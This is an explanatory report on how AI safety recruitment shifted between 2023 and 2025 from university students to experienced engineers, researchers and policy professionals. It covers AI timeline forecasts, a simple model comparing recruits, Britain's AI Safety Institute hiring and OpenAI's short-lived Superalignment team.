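# How AI safety turned to recruiting experienced professionals, 2023 to 2025

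## How people entered AI safety before 2023

AI safety is work aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some researchers experiment on existing AI models to find dangerous behaviour and ways to remove it. Others work mostly on mathematics and conceptual arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Engineers write the software that the experiments need, and policy staff work on rules for companies and governments. Many others manage projects, run events, make grants or teach. The field is small. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025.

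Until about 2023, people usually started on the path into AI safety at university, and it could take them years to enter the field. Between 2023 and 2025, several organisations put more effort into recruiting engineers, scientists and policy professionals who already had careers and could contribute within months. They most often explained this by saying that very capable AI might arrive within a few years. The change consisted of many separate decisions by funders, course providers, careers advisers, laboratories and governments, each with its own budget and reasons. Announcements of new priorities are weak evidence that the mix of people entering the field changed. Measuring the extent of the change requires data on hiring, grants and enrolments.

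### Who did the recruiting

Field-building means recruiting, training, funding and placing people in a field, rather than doing its research or policy work. In AI safety, organisations from effective altruism did much of this work. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out where their money or working time will do the most good, and many of them had concluded that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival. Universities taught almost nothing on the subject. Shortly after this period, 80,000 Hours still told readers of its career review of technical safety research to study by themselves because there probably weren't any university courses yet. The movement used its existing careers advisers, large funder and network of student groups to build the field.

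80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that researches careers and helps people move into work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems; its name refers to the number of working hours in a career. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Among other things it paid people to run effective altruism groups, or groups devoted to a single cause, at top universities, through a fellowship that *Community building can be a great early career move* recommended to students and recent graduates. BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs courses for people who want to work on such problems. Its founders were the team behind AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course that many student groups used. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI system able to do most intellectual work about as well as people.)

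It is hard to say how much of the field's growth these organisations caused. 80,000 Hours reports that when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in their choice of path. But Coefficient Giving funded many such projects, and people can't easily tell whether they would have entered the field anyway.

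### From a student group to a first job

A composite example is a computer science student who is 20 at the start of 2022 and has two years left in her degree. Her age is realistic. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future, and the median age at which respondents had first encountered effective altruism or related ideas was 20.

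Student groups were one way into AI safety before 2023. Students founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in the spring of 2022. HAIST and its MIT counterpart, MAIA, began with about 15 students who read papers together once a week. That autumn they advertised an introductory programme, drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130 of them in 13 weekly reading groups. Some 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote up the term, under three months after the programme began. Within a year of its founding, HAIST had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and roughly 50 more students in its introductory programme, The Harvard Crimson reported.

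The programme was adapted from AGI Safety Fundamentals, which took about eight weeks at around five hours a week, split between reading and a small-group discussion. That is enough time to learn the field's arguments, but it doesn't teach anyone to do the research, which requires knowledge of machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn from data.

Here she would probably have used Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. 80,000 Hours made the guide its top recommendation for readers who already knew the subject. Rogers-Smith told beginners to learn the programming language Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, then take a course in deep learning, the dominant form of machine learning, and then replicate a few important papers. Replicating a paper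 means rebuilding the system it describes until it performs as reported. He estimated that replication would take a couple of hundred hours. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, similarly said it would probably want to interview a would-be research engineer who could reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours. At ten hours a week alongside a degree, 200 to 300 hours would take five to seven months.

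The next stage was a research fellowship, a fixed-term programme in which newcomers carried out a project, usually under a mentor. One example was the second round of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran from 6 June to 16 September 2022. The earlier stages were practically its entry requirements, since the ideal applicant had some technical research experience and understood the field as well as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals. Scholars read and discussed for about ten hours a week for four weeks, did a two-week trial project with a mentor and, if that went well, spent eight weeks in Berkeley, California. They received $6,000 for the first two parts and $16,000 for the last, plus expenses. SERI regarded mentors' time as the limiting factor and preferred turning away a strong applicant to admitting a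 weak one. It expected many scholars in the following winter round to seek jobs at existing organisations such as Anthropic, DeepMind or Redwood Research.

Whether she also needed a doctorate depended on the job. Research contributors, who carry out projects that others propose, could do without one, but it was the default for research leads, who choose the projects. An older page, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety researcher career review*, still described a PhD in machine learning as the usual first step. Rogers-Smith thought that a decent chance of getting into a top-20 programme required, very roughly, one first-author workshop paper and another paper as about third author at a major conference. Few undergraduates manage that, so he suggested working as a research assistant for a year or more after graduation. 80,000 Hours later suggested a year or two. The doctorate then took four to six years.

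Our student did the group, the course and the self-study alongside her degree, so they added no time. She would reach the job market after about two years and three months, counting two years for the degree and fifteen weeks for the fellowship. One or two years as a research assistant and four to six for the doctorate would make the total between seven and ten years. She joined a group in early 2022, so she would finish between 2029 and 2032.

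These totals approximate her readiness time, the time between recruiting someone and their first useful contribution. They probably overstate it a little, because people could do useful work while still training. SERI hoped that scholars would be directly useful to their mentors as research assistants, and 80,000 Hours argued that a doctoral student with a good supervisor and topic might do work as valuable as anything she would do in an early job. People disagreed about doctorates, mainly, according to Rogers-Smith, because they had different views of how well doctorates train researchers, and secondarily because they expected AGI at different times. Rogers-Smith thought a doctorate looked bad if AGI was five years away, but that the timing mattered less if it was fifteen.

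Some people got in much faster. According to the older 80,000 Hours review, Daniel Ziegler left a machine-learning PhD at Stanford that might have taken him six years, prepared for six weeks for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job. Rogers-Smith advised strong software engineers to consider applying at once, since some posts on alignment teams required no machine learning. Anthropic held that experience of writing code was the hard part and that it could teach the rest. Andy Jones, an engineer there, proposed testing whether an applicant could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. He meant the test to pick out people who would contribute in their first week. Fast absorption, which means getting a newcomer into useful AI safety work within weeks or months of first contact, was possible for good engineers well before anyone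 organised recruitment around it.

### Why recruiters went to universities

Recruiting students made sense. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *The recruitment opportunity*, a pitch to prospective campus organisers, argues that talented and altruistic people cluster at top universities, and that university is the last time most people seriously weigh many different careers. A 20-year-old can change plans by choosing different courses, while a 40-year-old has to give up a salary and often a professional identity. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area, thought top universities might be the best recruiting ground in the world, because so many gifted people spend several years there at the age when they take on new values.

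Recruiting students was also cheap. Students and recent graduates did much of the organising, a university mailing list could reach a whole department for free, and by 2022 effective altruism already had more than 80 university groups to build on. A 20-year-old recruit also has some 40 years of work ahead, compared with perhaps 20 for a 45-year-old, though that advantage depends on having decades in which to use it.

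The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to estimate the value of this work. It guessed that a very good full-time organiser would help produce about ten people a year for the most valuable jobs. Using a rough 80,000 Hours estimate that one person in such a job creates millions of dollars of value a year, it valued such an organiser at tens of millions. It conceded that the recruits would take a while to reach their best work, and that allowing for those who would have come anyway cut the figure several-fold. I would be wary of the number, but the reasoning shows that recruiters saw delay as a tolerable reduction in the return.

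People were more confident in the strategy than the evidence justified. Rose reported in *Introduction & Takeaways* that university groups accounted for 65 to 75% of the influence that respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey credited to groups of any kind, and four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) for 40 to 55%. But groups and discussion platforms together received only 10 to 20% of the credit that respondents gave to everything on the survey's list, so university groups received at most about 15% of the total. Organisations such as 80,000 Hours received far more. Rose also acknowledged that the survey was by invitation and recorded mostly success stories. It could also provide little information about experienced people whom nobody had tried to recruit.

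Not everyone who entered the field was an undergraduate. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Demographics*, drawn from a much larger survey of the effective altruism movement, gives a median age of 24 at first involvement. The figure may be high partly because the question asked about involvement, and people often hear of an idea some years before they act on it. Still, 24 is the age of a graduate student or someone in a first job, and the Harvard and MIT reading groups also included postdoctoral researchers.

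### People already in work

In this report, a mid-career professional is someone with several years of work outside AI safety whose skills could be useful in the field. Programmes define the term differently, and before 2023 few defined it at all because they were aimed at other people.

In 2020, 80,000 Hours said that at least half of its effort went to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had at least a 5% chance of entering one of its priority careers. It listed people over 35, and especially those over 40, among the bigger gaps it hoped other groups would fill. Limited capacity was part of the reason. It expected to advise 200 to 300 people that year, could speak to only about a fifth of applicants, and had two staff working on headhunting.

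The programmes suited people with few commitments. A summer in Berkeley fits between two academic years but is hard to combine with a job that gives four weeks' holiday. MATS scholars received $22,000 for just under fifteen weeks, some of them part-time. 80,000 Hours cites median pay of $222,000 a year for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020, or about $64,000 over the same period. Scholars also learned only after the two-week trial whether they would go on to the main programme. A commenter on SERI's announcement worried that this would put off cautious undergraduates, but someone who had resigned from a job to take part had more to lose.

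People in the movement disagreed about how the student focus had come about. In a reply to *The mistakes of focusing on student outreach in EA*, one reader rejected the idea that the focus was a historical coincidence and argued that recruiters had increased their focus on students because students' careers were flexible. Another argument in the discussion was that many experienced people had heard of effective altruism over the previous decade but never become more involved, because there was less outreach to them and less for them to do. 80,000 Hours said in 2020 that it planned to gradually widen the age range it served over several years.

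## Why an earlier date for advanced AI favours people who can start soon

The computer science student in the composite example joined a group in early 2022 and would finish her training between 2029 and 2032. Whether that is soon enough depends on when advanced AI arrives. People in AI safety call someone's probabilities for that date their timelines, and "short" usually means within about five years. Dates from different forecasters are only roughly comparable because they don't all forecast the same thing. Some forecast AGI, and some forecast transformative AI, which changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Others forecast something narrower, such as when AI could do 99% of today's fully remote jobs.

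### How forecasts moved in 2022 and 2023

In the early 2010s, experts commonly expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cited a survey of 174 experts in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the median date among leading AI researchers was 2050.

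Ajeya Cotra, who forecast transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, also had a median of 2050 until she brought it forward to 2040. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) described her revision as recent in September 2022. At that time Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, gave even odds of AGI by 2041. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025), a guide for student organisers, reports that in November 2023 Cotra's median for the automation of 99% of remote jobs was 13 years away, or about 2036. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had for years expected that milestone by 2027. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, and Ord reports in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between the two surveys.

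ChatGPT came out between those surveys, in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. They probably explain much of the change among researchers, but Cotra had revised her forecast before either was released. A slower cause was that language models kept improving as companies trained them with more computing power. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on its podcast in 2026 that he had changed his mind as he came to see that every step worked in a cycle where companies earned more, bought more and better chips, trained better models and earned more again. Most of the revenue came after 2022, but by then people could already see that more computing power produced better models.

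If Cotra's 2040 date is right, the student would have eight to eleven years of useful work ahead of her when she finished. If Kokotajlo's 2027 date is right, she would have none, while an engineer recruited on the same day who needed six months to prepare would have about five years. In *Is the time crunch for AI safety movement building now*, a forum discussion from June 2022, one participant asked whether people worried about short timelines should leave community building for direct work on alignment. By early 2025, the guide for student organisers said field-building was "on a deadline" and told groups to prioritise graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two or three years. 80,000 Hours, which called AGI by 2030 plausible in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), suggested that others consider work that would produce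 results sooner.

### When to spend effort on a distant risk

This reasoning is older than these forecasts. In a 2014 essay, Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster, does the most good. One reason to wait is that distant problems are hard to see clearly. Someone who spends ten years making AI safer might learn that AI wasn't the main danger, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, or that industry would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

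Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should change course early. A person who acquires a skill early has longer to use it, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people can't make up for a late start, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered. Because there seemed to be 25 to 35 years left, he recommended more strategy, training and recruitment in the following decade, and more specialist research after that. He expected the best career advice to change in the same order.

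This is a good rationale for recruiting students, but it depends on having 25 to 35 years left. With five or ten years left, the problem is close enough to see fairly clearly, and growth has little time to compound. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, a movement becomes 7 to 87 times as large over 20 years, but only 1.5 to 2.4 times as large over four. Ord's argument would then support giving priority to people who can already do the specialist work.

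Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to prepare for an early date even when a late one is more likely. He split the future into "soon", the next two decades, and "later", the five decades after that. If AI came soon, fewer people would have had time to work on making it safe, so each extra person would count for more. He assumed that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total. The comparison comes down to three ratios multiplied together:

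value of work on "soon" ÷ value of work on "later" = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (usefulness of present work for soon ÷ usefulness for later) × (total effort later will receive ÷ total effort soon will receive)

His colleagues' median estimates for these ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By this calculation, work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, though they thought that scenario less than a quarter as likely. There were few estimates and they varied widely, with the five for the last ratio running from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, and there work on the later scenario came out about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models, and tentatively concluded that the field should put more into early scenarios. One of his examples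 of work better suited to a late arrival was encouraging people to consider careers in AI safety, since it could take decades to produce results.

### An engineer and a student

A small model shows what the argument implies for recruitment. Let T be the number of years until AI arrives and r the recruit's readiness time, both counted from the day of recruitment. The recruit does useful work for T − r years, or for none at all if AI arrives before she is ready. Nobody knows T, so the recruiter has to average over the possible dates, weighting each by its probability:

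expected useful years = E[max(0, T − r)]

In an example with invented numbers, an engineer needs six months (r = 0.5), a student needs five years (r = 5), and AI arrives in 4, 10 or 25 years. The five-year figure is favourable to the student, because the route through a doctorate took seven to ten years in the composite example.

| | Engineer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Useful years if AI arrives in 4 years | 3.5 | 0 |
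| Useful years if AI arrives in 10 years | 9.5 | 5 |
| Useful years if AI arrives in 25 years | 24.5 | 20 |
| Expected years, early forecast (50%, 30%, 20%) | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Expected years, late forecast (10%, 30%, 60%) | 17.9 | 13.5 |

The engineer provides 1.7 times as many useful years as the student on the early forecast and 1.3 times as many on the late one. If the two cost the same to recruit, the engineer is the better choice on either forecast. But experienced people usually cost more, and then the forecast can change the choice. Suppose the engineer costs 1.5 times as much. For the price of one student, a recruiter then gets 6.3 engineer-years or 5.5 student-years on the early forecast, so the engineer is the better choice. On the late forecast, the same money buys 11.9 engineer-years or 13.5 student-years, so the student is the better choice.

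The engineer's lead is slightly smaller on the early forecast, at 4.0 years compared with 4.4 on the later one. Both recruits lose useful years if the date is earlier, but the student loses a larger share of theirs.

Under the early forecast, the student still has 5.5 expected years of work before advanced AI arrives, and four of them come from the 20% chance that it takes 25 years. A recruiter who planned only for the most likely date, four years away, would conclude that she had nothing to contribute.

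The result depends heavily on how soon the student is ready. If the engineer costs 1.5 times as much, the student is the better choice if she can be ready within about 3.7 years on the early forecast, or about 6.7 years on the late one. Plenty of students do useful work before they graduate. One reader of the university-group guide objected that people with little experience of AI safety had often produced some of its best work, and that undergraduates would often look more promising than graduate students over a two-year period. A student who was useful after two years would have 8.0 expected years on the early forecast, which would easily make her the better choice at that price difference.

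The engineer's six months of preparation is also an assumption. If she needed two years, the five-year student would narrowly beat her even on the early forecast, with the other assumptions unchanged. Todd says that many people have made dramatic career changes within months. He recommends a crash course in the field, conversations with people at possible employers, a wide round of applications and, if there is time, a project to show employers. But he also says that many of the jobs are very competitive, and he advises people who get no offers to spend a year or two building a useful skill elsewhere, which would make their preparation much longer than six months. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord lists both a major career change and a doctorate among the things that take years to produce benefits.

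### What a useful year is worth

The model values every useful year equally, regardless of who works it or when. Differences in ability are easy to add. If a year of the student's eventual work were worth twice a year of the engineer's, her total on the early forecast would be equivalent to 11 engineer-years, which would exceed the engineer's total if no discount were applied. The model can account for the chance that a recruit ends up in useful work in the same way. If 40% of engineers and 20% of students did, the engineer's advantage would double. A recruiter would need real figures for both groups to make this adjustment, and the rates could as easily favour the students.

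Retirement also matters. A 45-year-old engineer with 20 working years left would retire five years before the end of a 25-year wait. Counting her half-year of preparation, her expected total falls from 9.5 to 8.5 years on the early forecast and from 17.9 to 14.9 on the late one. On the late forecast, she is then only 10% ahead of the student.

The model also leaves out the fact that people usually become more useful as they gain seniority. Todd guessed that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government position might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He used this to explain why a young person might build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that increase what someone can achieve later. The comparison is at least as good a reason to recruit an official who already has career capital, provided she is willing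 to move and her influence carries over to AI.

The largest correction may be for when the work happens. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tlevin compared starting a policy job in January 2027 with first taking a two-year master's degree. The example assumed that the degree would make each later year of work 40% more valuable through 2036. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2033, the two choices would be equally valuable, because seven years of work without the degree would equal five years at 1.4 times the value.

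He then replaced the single date with estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of when people would make the decisions that matter most for AI's effects: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% afterwards. With these estimates, the degree scores 63 and starting at once scores 60. Finally, tlevin weighted the years before 2029 three times as heavily as those from 2029 to 2036, and the years after 2036 a third as heavily. He reasoned that fewer people are working on the problem now and that they can aim at known companies, techniques and politicians. With the weights rescaled to total 100, starting at once scores about 87 and the degree about 60. He took the threefold weight from an internal survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and said his numbers might be totally wrong.

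Similar weights greatly change the comparison between the engineer and the student. If work counts three times as much when AI arrives in four years and a third as much when it arrives in 25, the engineer's advantage rises from 1.7 to 3.4 on the early forecast. On the late forecast it rises from 1.3 to 1.6, so she is the better choice even at 1.5 times the price. Someone who accepts the weights would therefore prefer the engineer on either forecast, and the main question becomes how much more an early contribution is worth rather than when AI will arrive.

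Forethought disputes that early scenarios deserve so much extra weight. It compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it more likely that a few people seize extreme power. If the two worlds were equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should focus on the 2027 world only if she could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

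Forethought found it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start immediately would meet that condition. It thought funders would do more good in the 2035 scenario, since money is hard to spend well before new projects and staff exist. It also judged outreach to school and college students much less valuable if automation comes by 2027 than in either later case. This supports preferring people who can start now, but Forethought was describing people who already know the field's arguments, organisations and norms, which an experienced engineer from outside AI safety may not.

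### Planning for several dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord's main objection to a strategy built on short timelines is that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away.

He applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of its value. When someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He lists training promising students among the slow projects that can still be worthwhile. He recommends that governments and academics prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects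 that people working on AI risk already do enough, and may even be betting on one.

A reader who replied to Ord accepted much of this but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. The reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The reader also expected work aimed at an early date to remain useful if AI came late, and work aimed at a late date to be less useful if AI came early. That seems right for an engineer who starts now, since she can keep working for 20 years if AI is slow to arrive. The argument is weaker for a recruiter who closes a student programme, because the people it would have trained won't be researchers ten years later.

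Some work also matters most if AI comes late. Forethought's examples include building an AI safety community in China and supporting candidates for junior political office, who may hold more powerful posts a decade later. It warns that postponing such work can have drawbacks. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field. A recruiter who counted only the first three years of Dafoe's work would have missed most of its value.

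A mix of recruits makes sense when returns diminish. The first few engineers may be easy to find and the next few expensive, or an organisation may have more use for a tenth student than for a fiftieth engineer. In the simple model, which leaves out diminishing returns, uncertainty about the date is no reason for a mix. A recruiter averages over the possible dates, finds which kind of recruit gives more useful years for the money and spends everything on that kind. Cotton-Barratt included diminishing returns in his calculation and suggested separate efforts for early and late arrival of advanced AI, because a single plan might serve neither case well.

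Todd's 2026 advice divides the work by career stage. The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026) reports that he had just published a rewritten edition of his careers book. He described three scenarios on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the first, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, bottlenecks delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop improving or become too expensive to scale, and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

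People could reasonably act as if the first and shortest scenario were certain, since the world would be least prepared for it, but a student who has just started college might not graduate in time to help. Todd argues that her ability to help rises each year, while the value of each contribution falls as more people join, so she should aim for the point where the two effects balance, a little later than the first scenario. He advises younger people to lean towards the middle scenario and says that established people can focus heavily on the first, because they have less to gain from further preparation. By his reasoning, a five-year training plan that began in 2026 would already be slow, because it would end in 2031, about when the middle scenario arrives.

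### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters still disagree by more than a decade. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts. In the forecast that Ord reproduced in early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then and about a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. In late July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032.

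In *Broad Timelines*, Ord uses Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, as his example of someone with long timelines. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. He and Kokotajlo forecast different milestones, so the 15 years between their medians may overstate or understate their disagreement.

Individual forecasts can also change before a student finishes training. The median forecast in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* was originally the end of 2027. The author later moved it to the end of 2029, then back to about the end of 2027.

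If the arrival date of advanced AI were certain, the engineer at 1.5 times the price would be the better choice for a date less than 14 years away, and the student would be the better choice for a later one. Counting from late 2026, the dividing line is about 2040. The medians from Kokotajlo and Metaculus are well before then, Ord's 2038 is just before, and Erdil's 2045 is after.

Kokotajlo's full distribution favours the engineer less than his median does. Ord breaks it down by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. If those periods correspond to AI arriving in 1, 4, 8 and 25 years, the engineer has 8.2 expected useful years and the student 5.2, a ratio of 1.6, which barely justifies the higher price. Nearly all of the student's years come from the 24% chance of a late arrival. If "later" meant 15 years instead of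 25, the ratio would be 2.1.

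## Governments and laboratories hire specialists directly from 2023

In the summer of 2023, the British government and OpenAI both began recruiting specialists directly into AI safety posts. The comparison between an engineer and a student assumed that the engineer could do useful work within six months, which depends heavily on her employer. A government department or an AI company with a post to fill can pay her from the first day, give her a specific task and seat her next to people who already know the subject.

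### Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce

In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of a new British government team set up to test frontier AI models, the most capable of the day, for dangers such as helping people launch cyber-attacks or make biological weapons. The team belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had about 1,500 civil servants. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that only one of those civil servants was a frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join in April. The government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

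Hogarth measured recruitment by adding up the research team's years of frontier AI experience. The table combines figures from his progress reports with one that the AI Security Institute gave in 2026.

| Date | Combined years of experience | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | over 50 | – |
| October 2023 | 150 | – |
| Early 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | – | over 30 |
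| Mid-2026 | – | over 100 |

The team passed 50 years of combined experience after 11 weeks and 150 after 18. If the 168 years and the 23 researchers in early 2024 refer to the same people, they averaged about seven years each, which is hard to reach by hiring new graduates. The measure favours senior people, since one researcher with 15 years' experience adds as much as five with three years each. It is a poor guide to how much work they did, because Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford, and Hogarth didn't explain whether people with a second job counted in full.

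The first recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, the nonprofits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group. By the end of October, Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI, where she led work on AGI governance. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced two more research directors: Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, and Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at DeepMind. Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling him in July 2023 that he might get some good people but probably nobody like Irving.

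Some of the early appointments were brief. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, spent six months helping to set up the team, then returned to academia and advocacy. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, had given up the role by February. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came on secondment while remaining on its staff. The Taskforce also partnered with organisations, including ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, and the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. It had 11 partners by the end of October and over 20 by February.

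The researchers had to prepare demonstrations of AI risks for the opening day of the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit opened a little over four months after Hogarth started, so anyone hired for it had to be useful within that time. Partners contributed to the early research, so it wasn't solely the work of the team's own staff. By February 2024 the researchers had begun testing models that companies hadn't yet released. *Our First Year*, published by Ilott and Leung in November 2024, reports evaluations of 16 models.

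However, most of the recruits Hogarth named already worked on AI safety or at leading AI laboratories. They could start quickly because they knew both the field and the technical work. The Taskforce shows that a government can assemble existing specialists in months, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly an engineer from a bank or a games company could become useful.

Moving a safety researcher from DeepMind to the government doesn't add anyone to the field, although the researcher may do more good there. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he thought technical work connected to policy was even shorter of people, especially senior people, than the rest of AI safety. He worried that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and wanted governments to understand the risks in time to coordinate. All but one of the many people he consulted before moving thought the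 Institute was the better choice.

### What the government could offer

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its second report that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join. AI companies offered more money, more prestige and more chances to learn. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, conceded that the government couldn't compete on pay, so he tried to attract researchers with the importance of the work. He could also offer early access to companies' models and enough computing power to run experiments on them.

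The Institute later paid specialists more than ordinary civil servants by adding a "technical allowance" to their civil-service base salary. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice open in 2026, lists most salaries at between £65,000 and £145,000, outside the government's usual pay framework for digital jobs. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The Institute also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level.

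At recent exchange rates, even £145,000 is less than the $222,000 median pay for Bay Area software engineers in 2020. The pension makes up much of the difference. But the Institute competes for people like Irving with the leading AI companies, which pay their researchers far more than that median.

The Institute later asked for longer commitments than some of its first recruits had made. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* advertised one post for someone who could work at least four days a week for at least two years, partly from the Institute's London office. Applicants for technical jobs generally send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. A mid-career engineer can do all this while keeping her current job, whereas scholars on the 2022 MATS programme had to start before they knew whether they would reach its main stage.

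### OpenAI asks machine-learning experts to switch

On 5 July 2023, a few weeks after Hogarth started, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, announced a new team in the company's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They believed that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade, and that nobody knew how to control it. They set themselves four years to solve the main technical problems, a deadline that would have passed while the composite student was still in training.

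The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. They first had to make sure this system was safe. Because people can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, the team would use other AI systems to help evaluate it. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model, and would deliberately train some models to have harmful aims to check whether its methods caught them.

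Most of this is experimental machine learning, and Sutskever and Leike argued that aligning superintelligence was fundamentally a machine-learning problem. They therefore urged people who had succeeded in machine learning but never worked on alignment to switch now. Members of OpenAI's existing alignment team would work alongside them. OpenAI also promised the new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to use over the four years.

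The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, which dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Later that month he joined Anthropic, where he continued to work on alignment.

The announcement is good evidence of the kind of person OpenAI wanted, but it doesn't show how many newcomers the company hired or how well they did. The dissolution shows a risk of relying on one employer to bring people into the field quickly, because the employer supplies the task, the colleagues and the computers, and can withdraw them all at once. An experienced researcher can probably find another job more easily than someone who has just left a different career to take this one.

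### The people that AI governance was missing

AI governance is work on the laws, institutions and company rules that determine how people develop and use AI. In June 2023 Sam Clarke asked a few people hiring at research organisations, think tanks and AI laboratories what kinds of staff they needed, and published the results as *Some talent needs in AI governance*. All of them were interested in people who could develop policies, which means working out what a government or company should do in enough detail for it to act. Some laboratory teams also wanted people to help put policies into effect.

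That December, Julian Hazell gave a much more specific answer in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy. He described twelve kinds of people he hoped would enter the field, drawing partly on conversations with governance experts about what skills they lacked. He wanted to show the field's talent gaps and attract applicants to a grant programme for people changing career.

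Most of Hazell's profiles combine expertise from one profession with a problem in another. One is a hardware engineer from a company such as Nvidia or TSMC who would design policies that work through computer chips. Such policies can fail if the people writing them misunderstand what chips can do or how companies make them. Another is an information-security specialist from a large technology company who would protect advanced AI systems from theft. Hazell also wanted machine-learning researchers to help with evaluations and threat assessments, and biologists with experience of biosecurity policy to study how AI might help people cause epidemics.

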